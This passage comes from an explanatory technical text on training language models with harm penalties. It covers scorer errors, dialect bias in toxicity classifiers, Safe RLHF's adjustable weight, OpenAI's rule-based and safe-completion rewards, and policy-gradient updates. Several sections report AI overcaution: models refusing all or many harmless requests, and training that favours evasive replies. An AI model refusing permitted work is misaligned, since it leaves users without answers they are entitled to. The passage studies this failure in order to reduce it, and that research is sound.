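The error rate rose from 10.3% to 18.8% on Plotto and more than doubled on toxic comments, though Peng and colleagues consider the change "likely inconsequential". Some of this may be chance, since the Plotto test used only 100 sentences. The test also came before the reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's text further. The accuracy also depended on new labels for each kind of text. The classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* did not transfer well to ROCstories, so the researchers collected new annotations and trained another.

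Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model for each of three rounds of training. The three versions classified replies as safe or unsafe with accuracies of 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9%. Accuracy probably dropped after the first round because the data became harder, as researchers began adding prompts they had written to provoke harmful replies. The cost models correctly chose the more harmful of two replies only 74% to 76% of the time. Much of that error may come from the labels, since the annotators often disagreed about such pairs.

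### When most penalties fall on innocent replies

A scorer with 86% accuracy can still penalize mostly innocent replies if immoral ones are rare. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 replies, of which 2%, or 200, are immoral. A scorer that is right 86% of the time on both classes penalizes 172 of these and misses 28. It also penalizes 14% of the 9,800 innocent replies, which is 1,372. Only about 11% of the 1,544 penalized replies are immoral.

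Test results can hide this problem because test sets often contain many harmful replies. About half the replies from Dai and colleagues' starting model were harmful, and at that rate 86% of the same scorer's penalties would go to harmful replies. As training makes harmful replies rarer, that share falls even if the scorer remains as accurate as before.

One remedy is to use the scorer only where harm is likely. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation service to score the harmfulness of replies to harmful prompts from 0 to 1, and a general reward model to score replies to harmless prompts. This prevents false penalties on harmless prompts, such as a question about pruning roses. However, the developer must be able to sort the prompts in advance, and an immoral reply to an innocent question, such as the chatbot's wish to see its dog kill the user's dog, goes unpenalised.

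If false penalties occur at random, they do less damage than one might expect from the 11% figure. In the example, an immoral reply incurs an average penalty of 0.86 and an innocent one 0.14, so the immoral reply is still penalised by 0.72 more. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a scorer that randomly misjudges good and bad replies. They showed that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of this difference. Bad replies become rarer if it is positive, with the errors only slowing learning, and come to dominate if it is negative. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks also showed the direction changing at zero.

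The analysis also suggests that false penalties slow training most near the end. Late in training, each doubling of the training time cuts the share of bad replies to a quarter if the scorer never penalises a good reply, but only to a half if it sometimes does.

A higher threshold can reduce false penalties. If 60% of the immoral replies but only 1% of the innocent ones scored above 0.95, penalising only those replies would give 120 deserved penalties and 98 undeserved ones, so 55% would be deserved. The scorer would miss 80 immoral replies instead of 28. Even so, Rad and colleagues' formula implies that, if the penalty were the whole reward, the policy would produce only about a third as many immoral replies late in training as it would with the lower threshold.

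A soft score, which makes the penalty proportional to the scorer's probability, also helps, but less. If the 172 deserved penalties average 0.95 and the 1,372 undeserved ones average 0.6, the deserved share of the total penalty rises from 11% to 17%. Both remedies work only when the scorer gives its mistakes lower scores than its correct detections, so neither helps with an innocent reply that scores 0.99.

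Assuming that errors are random is also optimistic. In most of Plesner and colleagues' experiments, random errors, drawn afresh each time, changed the scores of replies to programming problems. When 10% of the draws reversed the results for a whole group of replies, an 8-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for error-free training. When the errors affected individual replies, which is closer to how a penalty model errs, it ended at 0.863. The researchers note that these tests do not cover persistent blind spots. They also tested model judges, whose errors have patterns. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with the true test results.

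A trained penalty model normally gives the same text the same score every time. If it wrongly penalises one kind of reply, it does so in every round of training, and the policy learns to avoid that kind of reply.

### Sentences without their context

Some of these patterns arise because the scorer receives too little text. Peng and colleagues use a classifier that scores one sentence at a time. They point out that many stories require the hero to use violence for a good end, and that judging such an act requires more context. A classifier that receives only the sentence in which the hero kills the villain will probably flag it, so a policy trained with that classifier's penalties may learn to write stories in which nobody fights back.

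Adding the prompt solves part of the problem, but Ziems and colleagues observe that for some prompts, any complete answer breaks a moral rule. For example, one question in the Moral Integrity Corpus asks which family member the chatbot would kill if it had to kill one, and why. A scorer that applies the rule strictly will penalise everything except a refusal, even if the user is only playing a party game.

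Training a model on a different kind of text from the kind it will judge causes similar errors. Ziems and colleagues took a model that had learned to write rules of thumb for the everyday situations in *Social Chemistry 101* and applied it to chatbots' replies. People rated the relevance of its rules at 3.68 out of 5, and 64% of the rules were well formed. For the same type of model trained on conversations, the figures were 4.03 and 89%.

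### Dialect and mentions of minorities

The best-documented systematic error is mistaking African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, for offensive language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. One classifier marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic language, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't find the second sentence offensive. A soft score or a high threshold would not have prevented that mistake.

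With the penalty weight of 2 from the earlier examples, error rates like these would give an inoffensive reply in African American English an average penalty of 0.93, against 0.18 for an equivalent reply in the other dialect. A policy could then gain 0.75 in reward by switching dialect without changing what it says, about as much as it would gain from a large improvement in usefulness.

The bias comes partly from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, three-quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. The average answer was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.44 among workers told the tweet's dialect or asked to consider the author's likely race. A 2022 study, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews, found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less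 likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Mentions of minorities cause errors for another reason. Much abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in texts that annotators rightly label toxic. A classifier can then lower its loss by treating the words themselves as signs of abuse.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed that such errors carry over to the language model. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English. None of the four methods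 used reinforcement learning, but all depended on labelled examples of toxic text. A penalty model trained on the same labels would learn the same false signals of toxicity.

Results for newer scorers are more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies that a program had translated into African American English. The models picked the reply that people preferred about 4 percentage points less often than in the original text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Dialect can also make a scorer miss harm. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the reply that disclosed a PIN when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

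All 17 models scored the translated replies lower than the originals, but this may be partly because the translations sound unnatural. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten reward models by pairing the same correct answer with a question in standard English and one in African American English. Eight models showed a preference, but it was small and its direction changed with the subject. On average, the models favoured standard English for questions about algorithms and African American English for questions about logic and planning.

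These results come from general reward models on mostly ordinary tasks, so they do not show that penalty models trained to detect abuse are unbiased. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity classifier gave African American English 1.8 times the toxicity score of standard English on average, and 8.8 times the score for "identity hate". Ghimire argues that the cut-off people choose can do more harm than the biased score. A penalty that uses one cut-off for all text could spare most standard English but penalize a large share of harmless text in dialect. A developer can check for this before training by scoring pairs of replies that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention.

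### Values inherited from the base model

Even if the annotations were perfect, two penalty models could differ because they started from different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

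Across 27 positive questions of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. Among moral words, the Llama-based models ranked those about authority and fairness higher on the positive questions, and those about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

Different developers had trained these reward models on different data, which could have explained the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed for about the first third of training, but it never closed. The original language models, before any chatbot training, already showed the same difference in the probabilities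 they gave to the words.

More annotations can reduce these differences. When Christian and colleagues varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, about 100,000 were enough to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen models. Another team's pair of reward models still differed after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because the team's training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

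The Moral Integrity Corpus covers only 38,000 exchanges, so a penalty model trained on it could keep much of its base model's preferences. The effect on penalties is uncertain, because the experiments scored mostly single words and the controlled ones used small models. A preference for "freedom" over "love" may not change the penalty for a reply about murder for money. It seems more likely to matter for a reply about leaving a sick parent to take a job abroad, where people's judgments depend on how they weigh independence against family. A developer could look for such cases by training two penalty models on the same annotations but from different base models, then having people label the replies whose scores differ most.

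## Combining the penalty with a reward for useful replies

A chatbot that never answers incurs no penalty. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when it trained a model partly on human judgments of safety. After the first run, the model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, traced the failure to a shortage of training comparisons that ranked refusals of harmless requests low. As a result, the reward model had not learned that such refusals are bad.

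### A fixed penalty weight

In the weighted sum introduced earlier, usefulness − λ × penalty, the value of λ determines which replies training favours. Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that he sings badly, and the policy samples four replies. The cruel one contains a usable line but mocks the friend. The good one is honest and kind. The evasive one says only that taste in music varies, and the incoherent one is a jumble of words. The table gives invented scores and each reply's advantage over the average of the four.

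| Reply | Usefulness | Penalty | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.15 | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.35 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Evasive | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Incoherent | 0.1 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

With no penalty, training makes the cruel reply more likely, and its advantage stays positive until λ reaches about 0.23. At λ = 1, the good reply clearly has the largest advantage. At λ = 5, training reinforces the evasive reply as much as the good one, and even the incoherent reply gets a large positive advantage. If the penalty were the whole reward, the evasive and incoherent replies would each get an advantage of +0.25, and the good reply only +0.15.

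The good reply loses its lead over the evasive one because of its own small penalty. With a weight of 5, a penalty of 0.1 subtracts 0.5 from its reward, which equals its advantage in usefulness. That 0.1 may only reflect the penalty model's uncertainty, so a large weight amplifies the model's errors along with its correct judgments.

The evasive reply also gets a small positive advantage at λ = 1, but only because the cruel reply lowers the average. Once training has made cruel replies rare, a typical group contains only the other three kinds. The advantages at λ = 1 are then +0.33 for the good reply, −0.07 for the evasive one and −0.27 for the incoherent one. At λ = 5 the good and evasive replies are still tied, now at +0.07 each, so training never favors the good reply over the evasive one.

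The effect of the weight λ depends on the scales of the two scores. If the usefulness scores in the table ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, λ would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

### What a given weight buys

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out where a fixed weight leads. They use the result to choose among replies from a frozen model, but it also describes the best policy that training could reach when the reward includes a KL penalty with coefficient β:

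π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r the usefulness and c the penalty. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model produces each of the four replies a quarter of the time, and β is 0.5. The best policy then produces them in these proportions:

| λ | Cruel | Good | Evasive | Incoherent | Average usefulness | Average penalty |
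|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 44% | 16% | 11% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 7% | 53% | 24% | 16% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 47% | 32% | 21% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 37% | 37% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average penalty by 0.19 and usefulness by only 0.03. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers the penalty by a further 0.08 but lowers usefulness by 0.12, because by then most of the remaining penalty comes from the good reply.

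The average penalty never increases as λ rises, so a developer can set a limit on it and find the matching weight by binary search, halving the range of possible values at each step. For a limit of 0.05, the weight in this example is about 3. The 2026 paper calls this weight a "shadow price for harmfulness", meaning the amount of reward, after the KL penalty, that the model would gain if the limit were slightly looser. The search uses a small sample of prompts, so the weight can be wrong for users who ask other things.

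### Safe RLHF: adjusting the weight during training

Dai and colleagues also start from a limit, but they adjust the weight during training. Ideally, the policy would be as useful as possible while every reply had a cost of zero or less, which their cost model treats as harmless. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average cost instead.

Let J be the average cost minus the limit, so that a positive J means the policy is over the limit. The method attaches a weight to J, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the solution of

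max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of (average usefulness − λ · J)

This works like a game between the policy and the weight. If J is positive, a larger λ makes the total as low as one likes, and the policy can only recover by bringing the average cost down. If J is negative, the total is lowest at λ = 0, and the policy is free to pursue usefulness. In practice the two take turns. The algorithm updates the policy with the current weight, measures the average cost and then changes the weight by the rule

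ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J

where α sets the speed of adjustment. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero. In the last two of their three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues set α to 0.04 and the limit to −3, which is well inside the harmless range. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1. Then J is 2, and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost later falls to −4, J is −1 and λ drops back to 1.04. The algorithm uses a moving average of recent costs, so one unusual batch has little effect on the weight.

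The policy update weights usefulness by 1/(1 + λ) and the penalty by λ/(1 + λ). The two count equally at λ = 1, and the penalty makes up 90% of the signal at λ = 9. Raising λ therefore changes the direction of the update without making the steps ever larger.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They had GPT-4 compare each trained model's replies with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than the adjustable weight did.

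This comparison doesn't show that a fixed weight is inherently worse. By the argument in the previous section, a fixed weight equal to the value at which the adjustable one settles would have the same best policy. Part of the gap may come from testing only seven fixed values. Part may also come from keeping the weight constant throughout training, since about half the starting model's replies were harmful and a weight strong enough for that stage may be too strong later. Still, with an adjustable weight, the developer doesn't need a separate training run for every candidate value.

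Over three rounds, the share of replies that crowd workers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The workers also compared replies from the different models, and Dai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, so people would be expected to prefer its reply about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

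The adjustable weight was only one cause of the improvement. Dai and colleagues also retrained their scorers on new annotations in each round, and they compared the fixed weights only with the first round. Scoring usefulness and harm separately also helped. When they trained a policy on annotators' overall preferences instead, helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

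### When the average hides bad replies

A limit on the average cost allows very harmless replies to offset harmful ones. If nine replies have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. The policy could answer nine questions with extra caution and the tenth with instructions for a poisoning, and λ would still fall.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its experiments with Safe RLHF, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. Dai and colleagues found a much lower rate of 2.45%, but they used crowd workers' labels on a test set after three rounds, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The paper replaces each cost c with max(c, 0) before averaging, so that a harmless reply counts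 as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. The ten replies above then have an average cost of +1 and fail the test. With this change, only a few replies per batch remained unsafe.

Under the stricter rule, an ordinary multiplier update could raise the weight or leave it unchanged but never lower it, because no reply's probability ever falls to zero and so the average of max(c, 0) can get close to zero but never reach it. The scorer sometimes gives an innocent reply a positive cost, and a weight that keeps rising would penalize those replies more and more heavily.

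### A safety test before release

An average measured on a sample can also be low by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two stages. During training they use a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit

K depends on the sample sizes and on how confident the developer wants to be. After training, the developer tests the policy on prompts that were set aside and uses Student's t-test to compute an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to the previous one.

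Suppose the limit is zero and the test replies have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 replies, the 90% upper confidence bound on the average cost is about −0.10, so the policy passes. With 500 replies, the bound is about +0.09, and the same policy fails because the sample is too small.

The method still limits the average, but adding the standard deviation during training makes it harder for harmless replies to offset harmful ones. The ten replies in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 3.8, so with K = 0.3 the left side of the formula is about +0.34 and the batch fails. However, unusually harmless replies also increase the standard deviation, so the formula somewhat penalizes the policy for them.

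In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. The researchers also trained one 3-billion-parameter model with each method at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 other prompts and rated the new method's more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties.

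The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it concerns the cost model's score. The researchers trained that model on rankings alone, so its zero point is arbitrary, and an average score below zero doesn't necessarily mean that the typical reply is harmless. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but the researchers acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

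### A fixed penalty that switches on at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit but drop the adjustable weight, which they consider unstable. They maximise

average usefulness − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

with λ fixed. While the policy is within the limit, the penalty is zero and training pursues usefulness alone. As soon as the average exceeds the limit, the full weight applies. If usefulness runs from 0 to some maximum, a weight of at least that maximum divided by ε ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. For usefulness between 0 and 1 and an allowed excess of 0.05, for example, λ must be at least 20.

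The proof is about the best possible policy, which training may not find, and the limit again applies to the average cost across replies. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a limit on every single reply would make training brittle. Their costs run from 0 to 1, so an extremely harmless reply can't offset a harmful one as it can in Safe RLHF. But the limit still has to be strict, because with a limit of 0.5, half the replies could have a cost of 0.95 as long as the rest had a cost of 0.05.

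In practice, the researchers chose λ by trying several values. With a fixed weight of 30, their cost model rated every reply safe, including replies to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent. But many replies that were already safe became less helpful. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, only about half of the unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts became safe. The four-reply example shows the same trade-off, and the theorem doesn't remove it.

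Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model rates many safe replies as unsafe, an error that matters for any adjustable weight. They had a Safe RLHF policy answer 1,000 prompts. The cost model rated only 94 of the replies safe, but human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. For instance, the cost model rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith because nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Such errors raise the measured average cost, so the algorithm increases λ even when the replies are harmless, and the policy has to become more cautious to bring λ down again.

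People who compared the two methods' replies to 1,172 prompts preferred the new method's more often, by 677 to 455 for harmlessness and 602 to 503 for helpfulness. However, the researchers had replaced both the cost model and the penalty formula, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

All the methods so far penalise harm and leave it to the usefulness score to discourage evasion. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also penalise a refusal directly when the user deserved an answer. Mu and colleagues break the company's written policy into short statements about a reply, such as that it contains a brief apology, criticises the user's morals or provides what the user asked for. A model judge estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

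total reward = usefulness + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the weights w can be positive or negative. Which statements count depends on the prompt. For a request that the policy forbids, the best reply is a short refusal without a lecture, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and the forbidden content ranks last. A harmless request reverses the order, so any refusal lowers the reward. A message about self-harm calls for a third kind of reply, which acknowledges the user's distress but gives no method.

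Developers don't have to guess the weights. Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the replies correctly. For each pair, the loss is

L = max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

The loss is zero only when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the usefulness model scores a bomb recipe 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the rules add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 1.0 from the recipe, the totals are 2.0 and 1.0, and the loss falls to zero. There are so few weights that fitting them takes minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

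This procedure also lets developers check the combined reward before any reinforcement learning by counting how often it ranks a flawed reply above the ideal one. Developers who use a single penalty weight usually discover these ranking errors only after training a policy.

Researchers at OpenAI compared the trained models without knowing which was which. The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe replies but refused 15% of harmless requests, while the rule-based model gave unsafe replies 2.7% of the time and refused 3% of harmless requests. When Mu and colleagues removed the usefulness score for safety-related prompts and trained on the rules alone, refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. However, the rules already rewarded the model for answering, so this result doesn't show that a penalty alone is enough.

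The method depends on a capable judge. On statements the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest judge was right 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. The method also suits behaviour that a company can spell out in advance. A rule against lecturing the user is easy to check, but it may be much harder to capture callousness towards a grieving person in yes-or-no statements.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

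A year later OpenAI changed the formula. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward used in training GPT-5:

r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s, which corresponds to 1 − penalty, is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it declines but explains why and offers a worthwhile alternative.

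For the four replies about the singer, multiplication gives advantages of −0.235 for the cruel reply, +0.425 for the good one, +0.005 for the evasive one and −0.195 for the incoherent one. This ranks the replies correctly without a weight to choose, and the evasive reply gets almost no reinforcement. A small penalty removes only a small share of the reward for usefulness, so the scorer's uncertainty about the good reply lowers its reward by 0.08, compared with 0.5 at λ = 5.

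The formula only works if usefulness is never negative, but many reward models produce scores with no fixed range. If a reply had a usefulness of −2 and a penalty of 0.9, the penalty would raise its reward from −2 to −0.2.

Multiplication also limits how much a violation can lower the score, since even the worst one scores 0, the same as a harmless but useless reply. Suppose one way of answering has a usefulness of 0.9 but leads to a severe violation one time in ten, while a safer way has a usefulness of 0.75 and never does. The first averages 0.81, so training favours it. Under the weighted sum with λ = 5, it would average only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and training would favour the safer way. A developer who wants some harms to outweigh any amount of usefulness needs a penalty that can go below zero, or a separate limit.

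OpenAI made the change mainly because its earlier training rewarded models for deciding correctly whether to refuse, which made them depend too much on how a request was worded. Its 2025 model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound at a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly. The new reward scores the content of the reply instead. The accompanying policy allows a general account of how car thieves work, for example, but not instructions that would make a theft easier.

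To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On requests that could serve good or bad ends, the new version was safer. On malicious requests, it was about as safe as the old version, and its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. People also judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the old version's, and found the new version's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

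The new version's mistakes were also less serious. But the experiment doesn't show that multiplying is better than subtracting, because the new version had also learned from different example replies, and the old reward was based on correct refusals, not on a weighted sum of harm and usefulness. Much of the gain may come from giving credit for a helpful refusal, which a developer could add to any of the other formulas.

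Other companies combine the two goals less explicitly. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, describes a preference for replies that comply with the company's policy and are more helpful. This kind of preference balances usefulness against harm without a stated weight, so outsiders can't tell how much usefulness the developer would give up to reduce harm.

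### A mixed reward from 2026

A reward can also combine addition and multiplication. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that can look up written safety rules before they answer. A safe reply to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. For a prompt that only sounds dangerous, a safe reply earns 0.5 and answering the prompt earns another 1.0, so a refusal gets only a third of the available reward. Each faulty attempt to look up a rule subtracts 0.4. The total is multiplied by zero if the model invented a rule instead of looking one up.

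This design subtracts points for faults that a good reply can outweigh and multiplies the reward by a factor for faults that should cancel everything else. A moral penalty could work the same way, subtracting points if a reply is rude and multiplying the reward by zero if it encourages murder. A developer would also have to decide which faults belong in which group.

An 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 69% to 99%, while its refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.3%. The training also included example replies and a change to how the algorithm computes advantages, so the reward formula doesn't account for all of the improvement. The safety scores may also be too high, since the guard model that judged the final replies came from the same family as the one that supplied the rewards. Sorting a dangerous prompt into the wrong group reverses the incentive,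 because the model then earns 1.0 for an unsafe answer and only 0.5 for a refusal.

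## The policy-gradient update: how penalised replies become less likely

The combined reward assigns each sampled reply a single number, which the training algorithm uses to update the policy's weights. The penalty for a reply is fixed once the policy has written it, so the update changes how often the policy writes such replies.

### From a score to a change in the weights

Training aims for a high average reward. For one prompt, that average is

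J = Σ π(y) · R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible reply y, π(y) is the reply's probability and R(y) its reward. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The reward of a given reply doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute:

∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y)

There are far too many possible replies to compute this sum. But calculus gives the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), and substituting it yields

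∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y)

This is an average over replies, each weighted by how often the policy produces it, so an algorithm can estimate it from a few samples. For each sampled reply, the algorithm moves the model's weights in the direction that raises log π(y), by an amount proportional to the reward. If the reward is negative, it moves them the other way. This rule, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm.

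A simplified policy makes the size of these steps easier to see. Suppose the policy stores a separate score z for each whole reply and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The gradient for the score of reply i is then

π_i · (r_i − average reward)

As an immoral reply becomes rarer, each update lowers its probability by less. Suppose an immoral reply has a penalty of 1, and so a reward of −1, while every other reply has a reward of 0. If the policy produces the immoral reply 30% of the time, the average reward is −0.3 and the gradient is 0.3 × (−1 + 0.3) = −0.21. At 0.1%, the gradient is only −0.001. With just two possible replies and a step size of 1, halving the probability takes about three steps from 30% and about 500 steps from 0.1%.

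The simplified policy leaves out generalisation. In a real language model, penalising a common insult may also make similar, rarer insults less likely.

### Only differences between replies count

The probabilities of all replies add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero:

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

Adding a constant B to every reward changes the gradient by B times this sum, which is zero. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) uses this argument to show that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, but it must be the same for all replies to one prompt.

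A penalty of 1 for immoral replies therefore has the same expected effect as a reward of 1 for all the others. In the earlier example, the policy samples the immoral reply 30% of the time. With the penalty, each of those samples changes the reply's score by −1 × 0.7, for an average of −0.21 over all samples. With the reward, the policy samples some other reply 70% of the time, and each of those samples lowers the immoral reply's score by 0.3, because making one reply more likely makes the rest less likely. The average is again −0.21.

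The constant does affect the noise. If every reward were 100 higher, each sample of the immoral reply would raise that reply's score by 69.3, and each sample of any other reply would lower it by 30. The average change would still be −0.21, but a small batch with slightly too many immoral replies would raise the score by a lot instead of lowering it slightly. To reduce this noise, algorithms subtract a baseline close to the average reward from each reward.

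Subtracting the average also means that training can reinforce a reply with a negative reward. *RLP* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning during pretraining, gives an example with four equally likely samples whose rewards are −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The last sample has an advantage of +0.33 over the average of the other three, and one update raises its probability from 25% to 29%. Likewise, if all four replies to a prompt are cruel, training makes the least cruel one more likely. That is an improvement, but training can't reinforce a kind reply until the policy happens to produce one.

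### Where the lost probability goes

When a penalty makes one reply less likely, others must become more likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalising one token raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Raising a token's score multiplies its probability, so the most likely alternative gains more than its proportional share of the probability the penalised token loses.

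Suppose the simplified policy gives an immoral reply a probability of 30% and three acceptable replies 40%, 20% and 10%. One step of size 1 lowers the immoral reply to 24.1%. The 40% reply receives 79% of the lost probability, more than the 57% it would receive if the loss were divided in proportion to the acceptable replies' original probabilities. The 20% reply receives 18% and the 10% reply 4%. If the most likely alternative is evasive, the penalty mostly makes the policy more evasive.

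The effect is stronger when the penalised reply is rare. Suppose the immoral reply has a probability of 1% and the acceptable ones have 60%, 30% and 9%. The same step lowers the probability of the immoral reply by 0.014 percentage points, that of the 30% reply by 0.045 and that of the 9% reply by 0.032. Only the 60% reply becomes more likely. *SPS* (2026) calls this concentration on the most likely reply a "squeezing effect". *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that when a few options dominate, most of the probability removed from one of them goes to the others, and hardly any goes to unusual options.

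Repeated penalties can make the policy's replies more uniform as well as less immoral. They can also make an immoral reply more likely if it is already common and the penalty model fails to penalise it.

### One score for many words

The penalty model scores a finished reply, but the policy chooses one token at a time. Because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

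log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of this sum by one advantage, so each token gets the same weight. If a reply begins "Your singing is" and ends with an insult, the update makes the harmless opening less likely along with the insult.

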